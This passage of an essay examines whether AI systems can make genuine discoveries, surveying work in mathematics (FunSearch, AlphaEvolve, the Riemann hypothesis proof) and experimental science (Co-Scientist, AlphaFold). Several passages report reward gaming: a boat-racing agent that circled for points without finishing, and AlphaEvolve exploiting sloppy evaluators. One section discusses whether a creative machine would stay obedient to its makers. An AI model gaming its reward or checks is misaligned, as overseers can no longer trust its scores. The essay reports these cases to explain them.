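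Some of the borrowed words look trivial. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35 per cent of the gain. Other words came where the solution needed checking. In one answer, "Wait" appeared just after a total of 809 and preceded a check for double counting. But when the researchers inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, the success rate fell to 4.5 per cent. They suggest that training may have improved the model's ability to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong.

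Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found something similar in agents that act, see the result and act again. The trained models beat their base models at every number of attempts tested. Yet when both faced the same situation, the trained model's next action was better in only 47 per cent of cases on a programming task and 43 per cent on a game about crossing a frozen lake. Its advantage appeared after mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong action, the trained model still succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time in programming, compared with 22.9 per cent for the base model, and 51.3 per cent of the time in the game, compared with 38.6 per cent. Most of the advantage disappeared when the models had only a few turns.

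In Popper's terms, training improved error elimination more than conjecture. That weakens Sutton's charge, since he thought evaluation was what was missing. It doesn't refute it, because these models were catching errors in problems with known answers. They were also small, mostly with 1 to 32 billion weights, and the leading companies train far larger ones for far longer. The actual discoveries of such systems are better evidence of whether they can find something that no person already knew.

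### Research ideas, before and after the experiments

Most research ideas can't be checked by a program, so researchers have asked experts to judge them. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited over 100 specialists in natural language processing to write ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced them. The reviewers rated the machine's ideas as significantly more novel than the specialists' ideas and slightly less feasible.

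The machine was built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in June 2024. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. It therefore had a form of variation, evaluation and retention, but its evaluations were a language model's opinions.

The follow-up is more revealing. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea to carry out, 19 of them from people and 24 from the machine. The researchers spent 103 hours each on average, and wrote up their results as short papers. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers blind. The table gives the average scores out of 10:

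| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the machine's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on all four measures. They ended up lower on each, though with only 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance. Poor execution is unlikely to explain the larger drop, because the researchers changed about three experimental details per project and never the central method, and reviewers rated both groups of projects as equally faithful to the original ideas.

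The experts did badly too, so the result isn't only evidence that the machine's new ideas weren't good. They had preferred the machine's ideas before anyone tried them, and for most measures their early scores barely predicted the later ones. People also find it hard to judge a new idea by reading it, which is why scientists do experiments. A machine that could run its own experiments and drop the ideas that failed might do much better than one that only proposes ideas.

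The result is also two and a half years behind the technology. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gives models the same earlier papers that human researchers built on and compares the motivation and method of each side's ideas. That controls for choice of topic, but it compares only the ideas, not the results of carrying them out. Nobody seems to have repeated the 100-hour test with a newer model, so nobody knows whether the gap has closed.

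### Is creativity "just" recombination?

People who think language models are already creative often argue that human creativity is only recombination too. Deutsch accepts that people build their guesses from existing ideas, but he disputes that this is all creativity involves.

Every English book is a combination of the same 26 letters, but knowing this doesn't explain how anyone wrote a good one. Likewise, saying that new ideas are combinations of old ones doesn't explain how people find the good combinations. Someone who knows 1,000 ideas can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, nearly all of them useless. Einstein's theory of gravity combined physics with a geometry of curved spaces that mathematicians had worked out decades earlier. Others had access to both, but someone had to see that combining them might solve the problem of gravity, and then change both until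 they fitted.

Experiments on language models show that even recombination isn't automatic. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that rewarding models for single skills did little to help them chain different skills together, but rewarding them for the compound tasks helped. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models that had seen two-part chains to build longer ones, but models that had seen only the separate skills made no progress. Other researchers have reported that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills without examples of combining them, so the question isn't settled.

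Sun and colleagues tested all three of Boden's kinds of creativity by having a small model write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on single features, such as a rotating box or gravity, the model handled new combinations of them 60 to 70 per cent of the time. On harder versions of familiar problems, which stood in for exploratory creativity, its success rate ranged from single figures to 75 per cent. On the "transformative" problems, its success rate stayed near zero.

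This result gives Deutsch some support, since the model could recombine but not transform, but the evidence is limited. The transformative problems fit Boden's definition only loosely. They involved special starting positions that make a ball repeat its path exactly. Spotting such a pattern takes insight, but it doesn't overturn the rules of a subject as Kekulé's ring did. And the failure of one model with 4 billion weights in 2025 doesn't establish what all systems trained on a fixed reward will fail at.

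### Specifying what nobody has thought of

Deutsch's other objection is that nobody can specify a creative program by its outputs. Someone who orders a program to convert temperatures can specify it with a table of correct inputs and outputs. In *Creative blocks*, he imagines ordering a program that produces a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity holds galaxies together. A customer who listed the acceptable explanations would have had to create them first, so none of them would be new.

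A fixed reward avoids part of this problem. AlphaGo's programmers specified what counts as winning rather than listing good moves, and the program found a move they would never have listed. A proof checker provides the same kind of test in mathematics. Where an evaluator exists, people can specify what a new idea has to achieve without specifying its content.

Nobody has such an evaluator for dark matter, because a program that checked only the fit with measurements would accept theories like Hall's exponent. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* reports a similar worry from Roberta Raileanu, who leads work on open-ended learning at Google DeepMind. She says researchers can search for anything they can measure, but don't yet know how to measure what makes a discovery good. So the objection still applies to explanations, though more narrowly than Deutsch claims. The problem is how to evaluate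 them, and researchers might solve it a piece at a time.

### Could a creative machine be obedient?

Deutsch also argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that no one could make an artificial thinker obedient. A chess program can only try to win, but a thinker could play because it enjoyed the game, try to win with an amusing arrangement of the pieces, or refuse to play. To create explanations, it must be free to criticise any idea, including the goals its makers gave it. If he is right, a system that pursues a fixed reward isn't thinking, however impressive its results.

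Systems trained on a fixed reward sometimes act against their makers' intentions. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle for ever, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. This was an inventive way to earn points, but the program never questioned the goal of earning them.

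Whether this prevents discovery depends on how general the reward is. Before Kepler, astronomers described the planets' paths as combinations of circles. A program rewarded for fitting the planets' positions with as few circles as possible would have kept adjusting circles forever. Kepler gave up circles and found that the orbits are ellipses. But a program rewarded for predicting the positions accurately with any short formula could have given them up too, without disobeying anyone. People can also be very inventive while pursuing a goal they never question, as wartime engineers have been. Deutsch could answer that people are still able to question the goal, and that this ability matters even when they don't use it. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the engineers' inventions depended on that ability.

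Natural selection works like a fixed reward, because it always favours whatever leaves more descendants. Yet it produced people, who use contraception, take vows of celibacy and argue about what is worth wanting. A fixed reward can therefore produce a mind that revises its own goals, so Deutsch can't rule out a creative machine merely because people train it on a fixed reward. But engineers who built a creative machine this way couldn't be sure that it would keep pursuing the reward.

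## What have machines discovered in mathematics and computer science?

Mathematics and computer science suit machines because a program can often check proposed solutions for errors. If a language model writes 10,000 wrong proofs and one right one, a proof checker can find the right one without a mathematician reading any of them.

The proof checker used for most of the recent results is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, a mathematician writes the numbers as 2j and 2k and rewrites their sum as 2(j + k). Lean accepts the proof only if every step, including that rearrangement, follows from the axioms or from theorems it has already checked. A fairly small program called the kernel does the final checking, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof.

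A proof that passes Lean's check can still be worthless if it proves the wrong statement. Lean's main library, Mathlib, defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a careless statement about fractions may mean something its author didn't intend. The author may also have added an extra axiom, or Lean's kernel may have a bug. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions past bugs that let people prove 0 = 1, but also notes that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean proof, while several results without one had been retracted.

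Lean also doesn't assess whether a theorem is worth proving. It accepts a valid proof of 2 + 3 = 5 just as it accepts one of a result that mathematicians have wanted for a century, so somebody still has to choose the problem.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

For some problems, the evaluator is a program that produces a score, as in FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Romera-Paredes and colleagues described FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, using the cap set problem as one example.

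The problem concerns lists of n digits, where each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if, in each position, their digits are all the same or all different. The goal is to find the largest collection of lists that contains no line. For n = 2, the largest collection has 4 of the 9 possible lists. For n = 4, it has 20 of the 81, which is also the most cards that can lie on the table without a set in the card game Set.

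The researchers wrote a program that goes through the lists in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. They used FunSearch to find the function that sets the priorities. If every list has the same priority and the program takes them in numerical order, it keeps exactly the lists that contain no 2. For n = 8 that gives 2⁸, or 256 lists, but mathematicians had already found a collection of 496.

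One cycle of FunSearch goes as follows:

1. FunSearch takes two earlier priority functions from its store, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt, the better one last.
2. A language model writes a new function that continues the series.
3. The evaluator builds a collection with the new function and counts the lists in it. Functions that crash or take too long are out.
4. FunSearch stores the surviving function with its score, and the cycle starts again.

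The store is divided into "islands" so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else. From time to time, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts them with functions from the better half. After many cycles, it found a collection of 512 lists for n = 8.

Because the output was a short program, people could read it and learn from it. On a related problem, the researchers noticed that a good function treated some groups of digits as interchangeable. They restricted the search to collections with that symmetry and found larger ones. This raised the known lower bound on how fast the largest collections grow from about 2.2180ⁿ to about 2.2202ⁿ. People chose the problem and wrote the evaluator, and the language model made the guesses. Anyone could verify that the new collections contained no line, but it was not known whether they were the largest possible.

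AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, can edit long programs instead of a single function, and it uses stronger language models. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen had shown in 1969 how to multiply two 2 × 2 tables of numbers with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 tables with 49.

In a larger trial, the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Gómez-Serrano thought that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but AlphaEvolve let one small team cover many areas. The team also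 found that AlphaEvolve did better when the prompt included encouragement such as "You can do this", though they don't know why.

AlphaEvolve was also good at exploiting carelessly written evaluators. For example, if an evaluator tolerates tiny rounding errors when it measures the distances between points, a program can get an excellent score for a meaningless arrangement by placing many points almost on top of one another. Terence Tao, a mathematician on the team, reported that they had to guard against such tricks. People had to work out whether the automatic score measured what they wanted.

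### Elliptic curves of high rank

A record-breaking search in 2026 shows how far machines can get with a method that people already had.

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. The point x = 3, y = 5 is on this curve, because 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, which is another solution in fractions. Drawing more tangents and lines through known points gives infinitely many more. If mirror images are also used, this one starting point is enough to produce every such solution, so mathematicians say the curve's rank is 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two starting points, neither of which leads to the other.

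Nobody knows whether there is a limit to how large ranks can be. In 2006 the mathematician Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28. He built a family of curves that all have many independent points, then looked for rare members with extra ones. Searchers can't examine every member closely, so they first count each curve's solutions in various finite number systems. They look for actual points only on curves with unusually many such solutions, because those tend to have high rank.

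According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), AI-assisted searches using Elkies' technique raised the record rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. Mathematicians chose the problem and had the main idea 20 years earlier, and the new searches found better examples. A short calculation confirmed them, and anyone with the record curve and its 32 points can check by computer that the points are independent. Mathematicians can explain how the searches work, but the new curves don't show whether ranks have a limit.

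### An attack on HAWK

In two other results from 2026, a machine found the error in a conjecture that people had made, reversing the roles that FunSearch and its evaluator had played.

HAWK was a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers had entered it in the competition to choose US standards that quantum computers couldn't break. It relied on a geometrical puzzle. In a small version, you know only the squared lengths of two arrows, 5 and 2, and the number 3, which fixes the angle between them, and you have to find whole-number coordinates for both arrows. One answer is (2, 1) and (1, 1). In two dimensions you can find it by trial and error. HAWK's public key gave the lengths and angles for arrows in about 1,000 dimensions, and the private key was their coordinates.

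Cryptographers had studied HAWK for two years without finding a serious weakness. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of the keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing.

Halving the strength cuts an attacker's work by far more than half, because each bit of strength doubles the number of steps needed. Breaking a 128-bit key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If 10,000 computers each performed a billion steps a second, they would need about a billion billion years. At 64 bits of strength, the same computers would need three weeks.

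HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the attack became public, which suggests that they had no trouble following the attack. The model supplied this criticism, but people supplied the conjecture and the problem, since the designers had chosen the scheme and the competition had invited everyone to look for flaws. Nobody had put HAWK into use, so the error wasted only the time people had spent on it. Popper thought the purpose of criticism was to limit the harm from errors in this way.

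### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The other conjecture was much more important. Computer scientists had relied on it for over 25 years to show that certain problems have no fast solution.

It concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Each condition mentions at most three variables. The task is to determine whether any choice of values satisfies all the conditions. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ choices, or about 10³⁰, but better methods can skip most of them. Before 2026 the best took around 1.307ⁿ steps, or about 2^(0.386n), which is roughly 400 billion steps for 100 variables.

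Researchers had gradually lowered the 0.386. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases, for some constant c greater than zero. This is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under a stronger version of the conjecture, the best methods become hardly better than trying every choice as the conditions get longer.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of Impagliazzo and Paturi's conjecture that its AI had produced, along with a Lean proof. The refutation gives a method for solving 3-SAT in time whose exponent grows more slowly than n. For any positive c, the method therefore needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and stated that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human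 input. The two companies' systems had separately refuted a conjecture that most experts had been willing to build on. People had still supplied the problem, since Impagliazzo and Paturi had stated exactly what a refutation would have to do.

The strong version of the hypothesis is also false, because it implies the ordinary one. Many other results have therefore lost their support. For example, the usual way to count the differences between two strings of n letters, such as two stretches of DNA, takes about n² steps. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that no method could be much faster unless the strong hypothesis was false. Their theorem is therefore no longer a reason to stop looking for a faster method, though it doesn't provide one.

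The refutation also leaves open whether P equals NP. A method's running time can still grow fast even if its exponent grows more slowly than n. For example, a method that took 2^√n steps would need about 10³⁰ steps for 10,000 variables.

A method that is faster only on large enough problems may also be useless in practice. Suppose a method takes 2^(100n/log₂ n) steps (an invented figure). Its exponent grows more slowly than n, so it would refute the hypothesis. But it would be faster than trying all 2ⁿ choices only when log₂ n was greater than 100, which means problems with more than 10³⁰ variables, too large for anyone ever to write down. The refutation changed what computer scientists believe about the limits of computation, without necessarily making practical problems such as scheduling easier to solve.

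Impagliazzo remarked that the first version of the proof was unreadable. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Lean had already verified the argument, so they could concentrate on understanding it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

By then, machines had been solving well-known problems for months. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in May, OpenAI's AI settled Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The article also reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released 706 results at once in October. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was more famous than any of these.

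The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson explains that primes behave roughly as if each whole number x had a 1 in ln(x) chance of being prime. This rule predicts about 37,607,950,000 primes up to a trillion. The actual number is 37,607,912,018, so the prediction is off by only about 38,000. According to the hypothesis, the error for numbers up to n never gets much larger than √n, which is a million in this case.

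Bernhard Riemann connected the primes with the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. A zero with real part σ disturbs the count of primes up to n by about n^σ. The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero has real part ½, except for some that don't affect the count significantly.

Claude had worked on the problem before. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of the model had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. The paper lists Claude as its author. According to the paper, Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, Claude developed and verified the argument, and Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it.

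By October, AI had also proved that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) contrasts this proof, which human experts had unpacked, with other recent AI proofs. Aaronson thinks it already had most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory. But it allowed zeros with real part 7/8, and when n is a trillion, n^(7/8) is about 32 billion, close to the number of primes below a trillion.

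On 20 November Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version of it that covers a family of similar functions.

### Where the ideas came from

The proof derives from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a related problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution. If its degree is 1,000, it has at most 1,000 zeros, so the equation has at most 1,000 solutions. He then lowered this limit by making the polynomial very flat at each solution. If its first nine derivatives are also zero there, each solution counts as ten zeros, so there can be at most 100 solutions.

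This counting of repeated zeros, or multiplicity, is hard to imitate with ordinary whole numbers, because nobody can differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had seen two different ideas work together in a much simpler setting, and he directed Claude towards a corresponding situation for the primes. They looked at theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Mathematicians had used theta lifts for decades, but the new idea was to chain many of them together, so that each lift plays the role of one more repeated zero.

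Claude then proposed a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, so a sum up to a million needs about 1,000 lifts. In the announcement, Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) breaks the whole argument into three steps:

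1. The chains of theta lifts, together with a great deal of other number theory, give an upper limit on certain sums over primes. The limit holds at every point in a range from Y to Y^1.5, and there are such ranges as far out as anyone likes.
2. If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than ½, it would force those sums above the limit somewhere in one of the ranges. So there is no such zero.
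3. The zeros come in pairs placed symmetrically about the line, so a zero at 0.4 would need a partner at 0.6. Since nothing lies to the right of the line, nothing lies to the left.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. The other two use methods that number theorists understand well.

People did more than choose the problem. Alpöge had hoped since his student days to work on the hypothesis, and he saw that an earlier result resembled Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. Mowshowitz's summary of his timeline starts with an announcement by OpenAI on 6 October and ends with the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. The machine contributed more towards the end. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Alpöge also acknowledged that he had little command of some of the mathematics the proof depends on, so he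 couldn't have explained the whole proof when he announced it.

It is hard to know what either would have achieved alone. Claude had already failed once on the full problem with less expert guidance, although that was an earlier model. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a different, 940-page proof without AI, and Williams reports that he had shown it to colleagues months earlier. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo says the proof is far from ready and has a number of problems.

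### Checked in a day

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files instead of publishing a paper. He also produced a written version with Claude, but it was more than 250,000 pages long, and he thought it would be wrong to post something so unreadable.

Within about a day, other people had checked the proof for the hidden faults that a Lean proof can have, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes. Alpöge had proved Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted earlier, and two independent tools confirmed that the statements matched. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, which is about as good a safeguard against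 kernel bugs as anyone could provide.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems they depend on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the same kernel checked the complete proof in less than 28 minutes. Human referees can spend years checking a proof of a few hundred pages.

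People therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before anyone could understand why. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) says that the proof was certified before there was a version people could read.

### What mathematicians have learned from it

Mathematicians learned very little from the proof at first. They had long believed that the hypothesis was true, so the answer didn't surprise them. They wanted to know why it was true. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. Four days after the announcement, Williams wrote that the proof was too long and too rough for anyone to say whether it contained either. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has done much to promote Lean: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

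De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By that definition, mathematicians in November knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true but had no proof of it. That is an odd use of the word, since most people would say the hypothesis had been proved. But they are right that the Lean code doesn't give people the insight that proofs traditionally have. That doesn't settle whether the code is an explanation in Deutsch's sense.

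On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. It proves the same five theorems and passed the same kinds of checks. Most of the original evidently had nothing to do with why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge had expected something like this, and had warned that he might have made some strange choices in the argument.

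Work on versions in ordinary mathematical language had begun even earlier. By 22 November Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to 13 assumptions that it doesn't prove. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) then gave a full proof based on Sernau's arrangement. The proof is more than 500 pages long and relies only on published mathematics, not on the Lean code.

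Aaronson had guessed that mathematicians would probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. A complete written proof came much sooner, but that doesn't mean many people understand it. Tao had argued in a lecture that summer, which McBurnett quotes, that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for digesting proofs. He wants each result to get its "right proof rather than its first proof". Machines are already helping with the digestion too in the case of the Riemann hypothesis.

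*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) shows how the hypothesis follows from a limit on the average of certain sums over primes. The derivation is short, and a number theorist could probably read it in an afternoon. But it leaves out the proof of the arithmetic estimate behind that limit, and that proof uses the chains of theta lifts and contains most of the new ideas.

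## What have machines discovered in the experimental sciences?

An independent checker went through the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis in under half an hour. A claim about leukaemia has to be tested in a lab, where someone grows the cells, adds the drug and waits, and a bad guess takes as much work to test as a good one. Faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait, so a machine that does experimental science has to choose its guesses well and interpret the results correctly.

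### From DENDRAL to Adam

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum began work on DENDRAL at Stanford in 1965 to identify unknown compounds. A mass spectrometer breaks up a compound's molecules and weighs the pieces, and a chemist then has to work out how the atoms were joined. Knowing the chemical formula is often not enough, because the same atoms can be joined in different ways. Seven different compounds have the formula C₄H₁₀O, and there are 366,319 possible arrangements of C₂₀H₄₂.

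DENDRAL eliminated whole groups of molecular structures using chemists' rules about which bonds tend to break. It listed the remaining structures, predicted the pieces each would produce, and ranked the structures by how well these predictions matched the measurements. A later program, Meta-DENDRAL, worked out some of the rules itself from compounds chemists had already identified. In 1976 the team published the program's rules for a family of steroids in a chemistry journal.

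Neither DENDRAL nor BACON, which a few years later rediscovered Kepler's third law from data that people had chosen, could do an experiment.

Adam could. It was a room full of laboratory robots at Aberystwyth University in Wales, and Ross King's team described its results in 2009. Biologists knew that yeast must make certain enzymes, because yeast carries out the reactions they control, but they didn't know which genes were responsible. Adam worked on this as follows:

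1. It used a computer model of yeast's chemistry to find an enzyme with no known gene.
2. It looked up genes for the same enzyme in other species and searched yeast for similar ones. Each match gave a hypothesis of the form "this gene codes for that enzyme".
3. It took a strain of yeast that lacked the gene and grew it with and without nutrients that should matter if the hypothesis was right.
4. It measured how fast the yeast grew and tested whether the differences could be due to chance.

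Adam could start over 1,000 experiments a day. It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and the results supported 12 that had no earlier evidence. At the usual 5 per cent false-positive rate, 20 tests would produce about one success by chance, so most of the 12 were probably real. King's team then purified some of the proteins by hand and confirmed that three genes code for one of the enzymes.

This was new knowledge, and a machine, Adam, had both made the guesses and tested them. But King's team had chosen a single form for every guess, and Adam couldn't have suggested that yeast was doing something Adam's model left out.

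### How Co-Scientist works

A language model can state a hypothesis in ordinary English, so nobody has to fix its form beforehand. Google's Co-Scientist, which Juraj Gottweis and colleagues describe in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), consists of several agents that all run on Google's Gemini model. A scientist types in a research goal, and a supervisor program shares out the work:

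1. The generation agent reads papers and writes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts.
2. The reflection agent searches the web for evidence about each hypothesis and reviews it.
3. The ranking agent stages contests between pairs of hypotheses and picks the winners.
4. When the hypotheses stop improving, the evolution agent rewrites the best ones or merges two into one.
5. The meta-review agent collects criticisms that keep coming up, passes them to the other agents, and finally writes a report for the scientist, with suggestions for experiments.

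The contests produce ratings like those of chess players. In a typical scheme, two hypotheses start at 1200, and the winner gains 16 points while the loser drops 16. Beating a higher-rated hypothesis earns more points, so a hypothesis rated 1200 that beats one rated 1400 gains about 24.

Unlike in chess, where the rules determine who has won, here a language model decides, so a hypothesis might rank highly because it is well written. Gottweis's team checked the ratings on difficult science questions with known answers. Highly rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right about 78 per cent of the time. The ratings are therefore some guide to correctness, at least for questions whose answers are already known.

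Other systems follow a similar pattern. *TianJi* (2026) describes an AI meteorologist in which researcher agents argue as if at an academic seminar, with a host running the discussion. A "chief scientist" agent chooses the final hypothesis, and a separate part of the system then tries to verify it.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes ideas that a judge considers new from ideas that turn out to be valid. It counts Co-Scientist as a rare system that generates ideas and has laboratory support for some of them.

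### What the laboratories found

Gottweis's team asked Co-Scientist which existing drugs might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood. Specialists picked five of its suggestions to test, and three inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. These were fairly safe guesses, because there was already some evidence for them. The system also suggested three compounds with no such evidence, and one of them, KIRA6, worked on all three kinds of leukaemia cell the team tried. A concentration of 13 nanomolar halved the viability of the most sensitive kind, but the other two needed far more.

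*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes only that Co-Scientist, with expert guidance, produced drug candidates that were supported by tests in a dish. This falls short of discovering a treatment, since many compounds kill cancer cells in a dish but never help a patient. The test also lacked a comparison list of drugs chosen in some other way, so it can't show whether Co-Scientist chose better than a specialist would have.

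Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, used laboratory-grown liver tissue to compare three drugs for liver scarring that Co-Scientist had led him to with two that he had picked himself. Two of the three Co-Scientist drugs reduced the scarring, and neither of his own did. The result is encouraging, but the test was tiny. If two of the five drugs worked and Co-Scientist's three had been picked from the five at random, they would have included both working drugs three times in ten.

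The best-known test of Co-Scientist concerned how the same stretches of DNA end up in very different species of bacteria. The DNA spreads from one bacterium to another inside shells like those of viruses. After about ten years of work, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had found that the shells pick up tails from various viruses, and that the tail determines which species a shell can enter. They hadn't yet published this finding when Co-Scientist, after two days, ranked the same idea first among its hypotheses.

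Comparing two days with ten years is unfair to the biologists. New Scientist reported that the material they gave Co-Scientist included their own 2023 paper, which had already shown that the shells take tails from viruses in the same cell. Co-Scientist had to infer that the shells might take tails from elsewhere too. It couldn't have read the answer, and it chose the right step from many possible ones, but people had spent most of those ten years producing the facts it started from and then testing the idea.

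*Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), another survey, suggests that debates between agents can take them beyond combining existing ideas. These three cases don't yet support that, since two matched known drugs to known diseases and the third extended a known mechanism by one step. Scientists do a lot of useful work of this kind, but it isn't much like replacing Newton's gravity with curved space.

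Co-Scientist leaves the experiments and their interpretation to people. Robin, a system that the research organisation FutureHouse described in 2025, also interprets the results. To treat the dry form of macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, Robin proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do it. People ran the experiments, and one drug worked. Robin analysed the data and proposed another experiment to see which genes the drug had switched on. It then suggested more drugs, and one of them, the glaucoma drug ripasudil, worked better than the first.

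So a machine can carry an inquiry through more than one round of guessing and testing. The tests again used cells in a dish, and people still did all the physical lab work.

### AlphaFold predicts without a theory

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has been far more useful to biologists than any of these systems, but it doesn't propose hypotheses in this sense. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the position of every atom from the order of the amino acids.

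One of AlphaFold's main clues to a protein's shape comes from evolution. Suppose that across many species, whenever the 12th amino acid in a protein is different, the 80th is different too. The two probably touch in the folded protein, so a change in one has to go with a change in the other. AlphaFold learned in training to combine many such clues.

Like Deutsch's imaginary oracle, AlphaFold makes predictions without explaining them. It gives a protein's shape, but not the reason the chain folds that way or the steps it goes through. People can still use its predictions to build explanations. In 2024 Andrea Pauli's group in Vienna and its collaborators were studying how sperm attach to eggs. AlphaFold predicted that a little-known protein, Tmem81, fits together with two others on the sperm's surface. The biologists bred fish and mice without Tmem81 and found that the males were infertile.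 AlphaFold supplied the candidate protein, and the biologists asked the question and worked out what the prediction would imply if it was right.

Some developers are trying to make programs explain their predictions. Biologists have found out by experiment what the protein does for fewer than 0.1 per cent of the more than 250 million known protein sequences. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* points out that existing programs may correctly label a protein as a kinase, a type of enzyme, without giving anyone a reason to believe it. The model it describes writes out reasons for its predictions, which gives biologists more to criticise than a bare label. But a model can write a plausible reason for a label it reached in some other way, so biologists have to test the reason as well as the label.

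### What an 11 per cent success rate means

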